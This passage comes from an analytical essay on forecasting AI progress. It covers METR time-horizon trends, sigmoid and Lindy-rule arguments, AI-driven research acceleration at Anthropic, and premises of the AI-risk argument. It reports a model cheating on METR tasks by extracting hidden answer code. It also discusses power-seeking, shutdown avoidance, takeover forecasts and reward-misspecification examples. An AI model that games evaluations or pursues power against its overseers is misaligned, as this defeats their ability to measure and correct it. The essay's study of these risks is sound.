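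Success half the time is a low standard for work in which mistakes are serious or hard to spot. For the invented model above, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the horizon from 120 minutes to 24, a loss of 2.3 doublings. At the post-2023 pace, that would delay any forecast date by about 300 days. METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring 80 per cent mostly adds a fixed delay. It does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because that would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Anyone forecasting near-perfect reliability has to assume that the delay stays fixed there too.

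The choice of ability can matter far more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under that condition, models such as GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate, it would take almost 12 years to reach a working month. This measure is more relevant to concerns about AI systems that plan without leaving a readable record, while METR's is better suited to forecasting the automation of programming.

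The same multiple of the horizon can also represent different gains in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's plot. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern should hold for tasks longer than today's, which the 167-hour forecast depends on.

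### When the tasks become too easy

METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Once a model completes nearly every task, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. *How to game the METR plot* observes that getting a few of the longest tasks right, by luck or overfitting, can make a model's horizon much longer.

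Replacing the tasks changes the measured trend as well as the level. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. Because old models looked weaker and new ones stronger, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

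Errors in the human times affect the trend less. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without changing slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for such errors and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about 157 days of progress at the post-2023 pace. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would have led it to understate the length of those tasks in particular and so changed the slope.

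Newer models have also found ways around the tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same tools. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR said the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs. A forecast that includes points like this therefore depends partly on METR's rules about cheating.

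Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that models often master leading benchmarks within two years of release. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for AI research. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. These tasks can measure stronger models, but they make it harder to connect the new data points to the old trend line.

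### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success, and a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. METR has found that AI models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

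OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures on its staff's use of AI. The models completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79 per cent success rate at checking training runs but a 75 per cent failure rate on complex code for running models.

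Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with the benchmark trend. He estimated that the best benchmark horizon for 80 per cent success was 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

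Naam converted the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so it is not METR's measurement, and it lies in the range where METR distrusts its own tasks. Some of the delegated work may also have been impossible for anyone, and staff probably hand over harder jobs as models improve, which would hold the success rate down. These problems weaken his claim about slow growth, which covers only a few months, more than his claim that real work lags far behind. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any forecast date for real research work by five doublings, or about 660 days at the post-2023 pace.

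Some abilities have no usable trend yet. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show progress, but forecasters cannot calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades.

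### Erdil's case for starting from the brain

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, thinks this problem is typical. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025), he contrasts two ways of forecasting AI capabilities. One extrapolates from what AI can do now and how fast that has changed. The other estimates how hard a task is from first principles, using the brain's abilities and resources, the available training data and the cost of telling a system whether it has succeeded. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. He thinks reasoning from first principles is much better for tasks that AI cannot do or does very badly, which he expects to provide most of its future economic value.

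One of Erdil's examples is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the roughly 20 per cent of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23 per cent of those would be profitable, and multiplied the resulting 4.6 per cent by a modest saving on each task. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but objects that it leaves out everything AI cannot yet do. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which does not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

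Erdil starts from the fact that the human brain can do such tasks. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so a brain learns what it knows with about 10²⁴ operations. Developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and Erdil argues from the physical limits on computation that this cannot have taken more than 10⁴⁵ operations.

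Erdil then assumes that the search for the algorithm will end somewhere between the computation developers have already used, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations in total, and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. If the total starts at 10³⁰ and grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this in case his model is wrong, leaving a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

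This gives an answer where a benchmark trend would give none, or an absurdly late date, because current scores are near zero. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed range: starting from 10²⁶ lowers the 20 per cent to 16, and a ceiling of 10⁴⁰ would raise it to 30. Nothing known about algorithms shows that each power of ten is equally likely. The thousandfold growth by 2030 is also an extrapolation, so Erdil still relies on a trend, though he uses one in computing power, which he trusts more than one in ability. His argument is most useful as a warning against treating today's failures as permanent.

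### A range of dates for one ability

On METR's measure, the table supports a forecast that at some time between mid-2026 and late 2028, an AI model will complete half of the self-contained, automatically scored software tasks that take a person a working month. The early end of that range has already passed, and METR's old tasks were too short to show whether any model met it. A good argument for one window would narrow the range. A forecast about real research work would have later dates and a wider range, because a constant 33-fold gap at the slowest pace moves the far end into 2031. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to set out scenarios to prepare for, not single dates to plan around. With this trend, that means preparing for both the early and the late dates, and treating what the systems would then do as a separate question.

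## Judging whether the trend will hold

The last section gave a range of dates, from mid-2026 to late 2028, for when METR's time horizon would reach one working month. Every date in that range depends on the horizon continuing to double at a steady pace. The pace could fall, because no exponential trend can continue forever, or rise, because AI now does some of the research that produces better AI.

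### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that growth might already be levelling off. The three work at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton business school. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later flattens:

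*h* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* is the horizon, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the early growth rate. The curve is steepest at the inflection point, *t*₀, where it reaches half its ceiling. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

Their sigmoid fitted the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They warned that the comparison is unfair because they fitted their curve to the raw horizons, which gave the most weight to the few longest and most recent ones, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms. They also had no later data to test the fit on. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they accepted that exponential growth might well continue.

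The next models went well past this curve. METR's revised tasks give GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point, a horizon of 214 minutes. If that was about half the ceiling, the ceiling was about seven hours. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its plot. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) uses a figure of about 12 hours for that model. Its uncertainty interval starts at 5.3 hours, so this result alone did not rule out the ceiling. But Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with a horizon above 16 hours, a range in which METR no longer trusts its tasks.

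Anyone fitting a sigmoid to a young trend would run into the same failure, because the cause is mathematical. A sigmoid falls short of the exponential it started out as by the fraction *h* / *K*, the horizon divided by its ceiling. A model that has reached a tenth of the ceiling is only 10 per cent below the exponential, and the measurements are much less precise than that. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave an upper bound 2.3 times its central estimate. The sigmoid and the exponential differ by that factor only once the horizon has reached 57 per cent of the ceiling. Before then, someone can multiply the ceiling by a thousand, move the inflection point ten doublings later, and get almost the same curve through the existing points. This is why METR prefers an exponential.

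The tasks can also make a steady trend appear to bend. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so steadily improving models would seem to advance quickly through that range and then slow down.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, meaning the training in step-by-step thinking that OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. When one technology flattens while the next is still climbing, their product can look like an unbroken exponential. They proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. They estimate the inflection points at November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning.

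This version stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview hardly test it, and by July METR's old tasks were too easy to test it. The evidence since then is against a plateau. Kinniment and colleagues report in the title of METR's November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly". But the model predicts a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and its supporters could attribute any further growth to such a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether one is likely.

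The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth METR has measured since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A developer that spends 1 per cent of its computing power on this training can increase that amount almost a hundredfold by shifting it from other uses, but afterwards the amount can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power. The forecast may be wrong, but unlike a sigmoid fitted to 15 points, it includes a cause and a quantity to watch.

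### Forecasters who expected a plateau too soon

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander gave the Wharton curve first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place went to the World Energy Outlook, whose forecasters expected solar installations to level off or dip year after year, while solar power kept growing at the same rate. Third place went to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly predicted that the fall was about to slow, but it usually continued at the same pace. Alexander accepts that birth rates must stop falling at some point, and thinks South Korea's may have done so last year, but he argues that knowing a trend must end gives a forecaster no reason to think it will end now.

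Alexander's list of failed plateau forecasts leaves out the successful ones, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Some trends did stop. Yudkowsky notes that the speed of individual processors stopped following its exponential trend in 2004, while the number of transistors on a given area of chip kept growing. Anyone who had extended both curves in 2003 would have been right about one and badly wrong about the other, and could not have known which from the earlier data. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody wanted to pay for the next technology.

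He suggests an engineer and an economist could have predicted that, just as an epidemiologist can predict when an outbreak will peak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. He agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast its end, and offers a default rule for people who do not understand it.

### The Lindy rule

Lindy's Law is the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In Alexander's example, a visitor who learns that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would have to be extraordinarily lucky to have arrived in the last hour before the next eruption. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

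The reasoning assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment in the process. If so, the share of the process that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that is *t* years old will last at least *s* more years only if that share is less than *t* / (*t* + *s*), and the probability of this is *t* / (*t* + *s*). The general form, a Pareto distribution, raises it to a power *a*, called the index:

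P(at least *s* more years) = (*t* / (*t* + *s*))^*a*

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *t* is 7. With an index of 1, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent, which is the figure he gives. With an index of 2, the chance is 1 − (7/9)², or 40 per cent.

Alexander states the rule in two ways that imply different Pareto indices. If the *median* remaining time equals the trend's age, the index is 1 and the average remaining time is infinite. If the *average* remaining time equals the trend's age, the index is 2 and the median is only 2.9 years. He says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

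The start date matters more than the index. Ge and colleagues' account suggests dating the trend from the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. The trend was then 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and an index of 1 gives a 55 per cent chance that it ends within two years. Someone who counts AI as part of Kurzweil's trend in cheaper computing, and dates that trend from 1910, gets less than 2 per cent. The rule does not determine which trend AI belongs to, so a forecaster needs a view about what has been causing the progress in order to choose.

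The rule also assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages, since the chance of its ending in any given year is roughly *a* / *t*. This is not true of every process. An epidemic, for example, becomes more likely to end as it runs out of people to infect. AI progress has depended on spending that grows every year, and a company can double its spending more easily when that spending is small than when it already buys much of the world's supply of chips. People are also unlikely to have started asking about the trend at a random moment, because they noticed it when it became spectacular.

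Another difficulty is that the rule covers any change in the trend's shape, including acceleration, so the 22 per cent is not the probability that AI progress will slow down. METR's doubling time had already shortened in about 2024, and on a strict reading the trend's age should be counted from then.

The rule is meant for people who don't know whether a trend will hold, yet it can produce startling forecasts. If the horizon doubled every 131 days for another seven years, it would double more than 19 times, growing from 12 hours to over 4,000 working years. Even with METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, it would reach about 50 working years. Few people who say they don't know whether the trend will hold would give even odds to that forecast.

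Alexander uses the rule mainly to put the burden of proof on people who are sure that progress will stop short of some dangerous level. It works for that purpose, since anyone who predicts a plateau within two years should be able to give a reason, such as a shortage of data, money or electricity. The 22 per cent figure is only a placeholder until someone has looked at the causes.

### The Lucas critique

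In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may fail under another, because the policy changes the behaviour that produced the pattern. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, in years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation to continue and changed their decisions. The curve shifted, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what they are able to do, which a change of policy does not change.

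Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Kurzweil's chart of Moore's Law. In this case, the change comparable to the new policy is the switch from human engineers to engineers who run on the chips they design. In his naive calculation, the first doubling after the switch takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so all the doublings together take 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months.

Kurzweil suggested in reply that chips might become harder to improve as fast as the engineers became more capable, which would keep the doublings 18 months apart. Yudkowsky thought this would be a remarkable coincidence. He also argued that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved exponential improvement.

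The second argument has a gap, because human effort did not stay constant. Yudkowsky notes that Intel invested exponentially more money and researcher-hours in each generation of chips. Difficulty could have been rising steeply all along while growing effort made up for it, and that would require no coincidence. Yudkowsky's best answer is that computing power grew faster than the investment did. Nobody knows whether this would remain true once computers did the research, but if it did, each round of improvement would supply more than enough research effort for the next.

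In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the paper, a sceptic objects that nobody measures the "difficulty" in such arguments, whereas the number of transistors on a chip is a solid observation. An imagined difficulty curve can indeed be drawn to give almost any forecast. But the alternative, assuming that the old curve will continue whoever does the research, becomes absurd in extreme cases. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times faster than people, so that a year of thought takes them 31 seconds. They might still have to wait for factories and experiments, but it would be strange if they needed exactly 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip.

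Lucas's original point about policy also applies to AI. METR measured its trend while companies were racing one another, and forecasters may learn little from it about a world in which the companies have agreed to slow down. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. An alarming forecast may itself help break the trend if people believe it.

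### How a small change in each doubling adds up

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long each doubling of AI's ability would take compared with the last. Suppose each doubling makes research *s* times faster and the next doubling *d* times harder. The next doubling then takes *q* = *d* / *s* times as long as the last. In Yudkowsky's deliberately naive calculation, research gets twice as fast and no harder, so *q* is 0.5. In Kurzweil's reply, speed and difficulty both double, so *q* is 1 and exponential growth continues at its old rate. If the first doubling takes 6 months, infinitely many doublings take 6 / (1 − *q*) months in total when *q* is below 1. Otherwise, the total time grows without limit.

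| *q* | First four doublings (months) | Growth after one year | Growth after two years | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 | 4.9-fold | about 150-fold | 30 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4-fold | 16-fold | No limit |
| 1.2 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4 | 3.6-fold | 9-fold | No limit |

After one year, the three cases are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with METR's measurements. After two years, the fastest is about 16 times ahead of the slowest. Forecasters who wait to estimate *q* from the curve will therefore learn it late.

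Ability would not actually become infinite after 30 months. Growth would keep speeding up until something outside the loop held it back, and *q* would then rise. Suppose AI does four fifths of the work in a research project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, a 3.6-fold speed-up. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5-fold. As the remaining work takes up a larger share of the time, further gains in ability speed research up less. *q* could therefore be below 1 for a few doublings and above 1 later, which would produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

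### Evidence from Anthropic

The most direct evidence about this loop comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

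A faster trend does not show that AI caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

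The estimate depends heavily on the data METR chose. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4, and by the same calculation, AI accounts for a speed-up of only 1.3. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

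Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be read in several ways. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in private than in public. Its public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

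A single increase in speed also cannot determine *q*. A company that becomes 1.7 times as fast after adopting coding agents may have made a one-time gain, or it may be at the start of a series of doublings that each take less time than the last. METR's best evidence for a series is that it saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Lorica limits it to the next year.

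A steady pace would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose AI wrote most of a company's code and the company's benchmark scores still rose along their old line. Progress can stay on that line even after AI becomes essential to it, if each new gain gets harder to find as AI contributes more. This is Kurzweil's reply to Yudkowsky, with *q* close to 1. We therefore couldn't rule out the loop because the curve was steady, or conclude that the loop was strong because AI wrote most of the code.

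Running experiments could still become a bottleneck later, because faster thinking does not produce more computing power to run them on. AI could ease the shortage by choosing better experiments, but that takes judgement that is hard to train. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, and poorly where success is vague or takes a long time to show, as when choosing a new research direction. METR's low opinion of the evaluations that AI designed suggests that such work still needs people. Much of Anthropic's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, so the speed-up may not carry over to work that needs this judgement.

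A controlled trial would be better evidence than benchmark trends, but AI has made such trials harder to run. When METR tried to repeat its earlier trial of programmers working with and without AI, some refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested, and that the method had become unreliable.

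### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75. By April the time-horizon trend was running faster than expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

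In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying on the time horizon alone and began also using companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the curve should accelerate, and the answer greatly changes the predicted date. More data points would not settle these questions, because they concern the link between the curve and the event it is used to predict.

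METR's report on Anthropic then changed their dates more than any other evidence. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They use the term for AI so good at research that a company would prefer it, with no human researchers, to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

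| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of a causal model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

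The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use recent data from Anthropic and METR's findings affect more than one. If Anthropic's recent rapid gains were partly a one-off, several rows would be wrong for the same reason.

Another problem with the last row is that it keeps only the runs of the group's causal model that match a speed-up of 1.7. This treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact and discards nearly everything the model had predicted. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

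Suppose instead that METR would report such a figure half the time if the speed-up was real, and a tenth of the time if it was smaller. The report then raises a prior probability of 4 per cent for a real speed-up of that size to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.096), or 17 per cent, and a prior of 20 per cent to 56 per cent. The higher prior is defensible because Lifland and colleagues now think that the model was wrong and list possible reasons. They also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Their new dates therefore depend largely on how much one trusts a single partly redacted report, and a reader who trusts it less should expect later dates.

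Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many people remain sceptical. Christiano's warning assumes that such systems would try to take over, a mechanistic premise that the others' dates for automated research do not need.

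### How far ahead a curve can be trusted

The choice between these causes changes the forecast date only a little for a near target but a great deal for a distant one. The table assumes that the best model had a horizon of 16 hours on 8 May 2026 and that the first doubling takes 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023. It shows when the horizon would reach a working month, a working year of 2,000 hours and a working century.

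| Target | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | April 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| Working year | October 2027 | November 2028 | December 2030 |
| Working century | January 2028 | March 2031 | December 2045 |

The dates for the working month are only seven months apart, so a forecaster can reasonably extend the curve without settling what drives it. But the dates for the working century are 18 years apart. The past data fit all three columns, so a forecaster who names a date for the century has chosen a value of *q*, even if they only drew a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

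The choice needs mechanistic reasons, such as how much human work still slows AI research, whether new gains are getting harder to find, and how long budgets can keep growing. Evidence from 2026 makes a *q* below 1 more plausible for the next year or so than it was in 2025, at least at Anthropic and on tasks a computer can check, but it gives little guidance about the doublings after that. The case for a strong loop improves if capability at other companies also grows faster than computing power can explain. If growth slows once reinforcement learning has its full share of the budget, much of the recent speed was a one-off gain.

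## Testing the argument from goal-directed optimisation

A capability curve cannot show that AI will harm anyone, so most forecasters of catastrophe support that claim with a mechanistic argument that has four premises. For each premise, the table separates the questions that reasoning alone can address from those that depend on facts about the systems people build.

| Premise | What theory can address | What depends on evidence |
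|---|---|---|
| Highly capable systems will be goal-directed | Whether inconsistent preferences are costly | What training produces and what customers want |
| Their goals will differ from ours | Whether intelligence rules out any goals | How far trained goals stray, and in which direction |
| Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Whether these help with many possible goals | Whether they are worth the cost for the goals systems really have |
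| A sufficiently capable system would succeed | Very little | How much intelligence achieves against people who have other advantages |

The premise about resources and shutdown is mainly theoretical, and the other three are mainly empirical. None of the four is inferred by extrapolating a trend.

### Whether capable systems will pursue goals

Goal-directed systems are commercially attractive because someone who can give a system an objective doesn't have to work out the steps. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts accepts this incentive but doubts that it leads all the way to a system that would take over the world for the sake of its goal. Her essay lists many gaps in the argument and sketches how the future might look if each gap mattered.

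The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives a more theoretical reason in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk. He describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will keep driving in circles and never be better off by their own standards. If they would also pay a dollar for each preferred move, three moves would bring them back to where they started, three dollars poorer. Arguments of this kind, called coherence arguments, rely on a theorem from economics. It says roughly that an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them, including any that nobody had yet exploited.

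The losses may be too small to have this effect. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or if it refuses to bet. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort. Grace adds that a system might try to correct itself and fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict about oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, it is as inconsistent as before, because it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples.

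Another objection is that any behaviour can be described as maximising something. A traveller who drives in circles is maximising utility if the utility function assigns 1 to that exact series of movements and 0 to every other. A rock maximises utility in the same sense if the function gives the highest value to lying still. The claim that an advanced system will maximise expected utility therefore predicts nothing unless it specifies what the system's utility depends on.

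Defenders can reply that they mean utility that depends on outcomes in the world, such as which city the traveller ends up in. The circling traveller then doesn't count as maximising utility, so the claim rules out some behaviour. But a system might be perfectly consistent and care instead about how it acts, such as whether it follows its instructions at each step. Coherence arguments don't show that it will care about outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that AI agents maximise expected utility because this is the usual assumption in the field, but he is sceptical of the argument that sufficiently optimised agents must do so.

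Grace describes a range of systems between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. A somewhat better system would also open and close the windows, and something close to a maximiser would renovate the house, fund research and build a mining empire, all to control the temperature. She thinks a large collection of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to do so. If maximisers tend to cause expensive damage, customers will prefer systems that optimise less aggressively, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

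This objection is only partly right about the market. Grace imagined a world in which most demand was for systems that transform an input into an output, but companies have since built and sold many agents that work for hours towards an objective. Those agents need not be maximisers, though, and most could stay near the mild end of Grace's range. Defenders answer that one developer building a more single-minded system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument then depends on whether such a system could overpower everyone else, including the milder systems.

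### Whether their goals would differ from ours

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent values for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

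Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, he says, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well how to move all his suffering to Tuesdays.

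The orthogonality thesis is plausible, but it covers only which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is much less obvious now that developers train systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

The case that AI goals will go wrong rests on how training works. In his critique *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reviews two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Second, an agent may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well,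 and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts that such errors will occur and may escape notice, but he denies that they are anywhere near large enough to cause catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to people losing control, or one that values something else so much that it outweighs their loss. Thorstad notes that many of the known examples involve very simple agents, and he argues that language models understand human wishes too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research,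 it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives.

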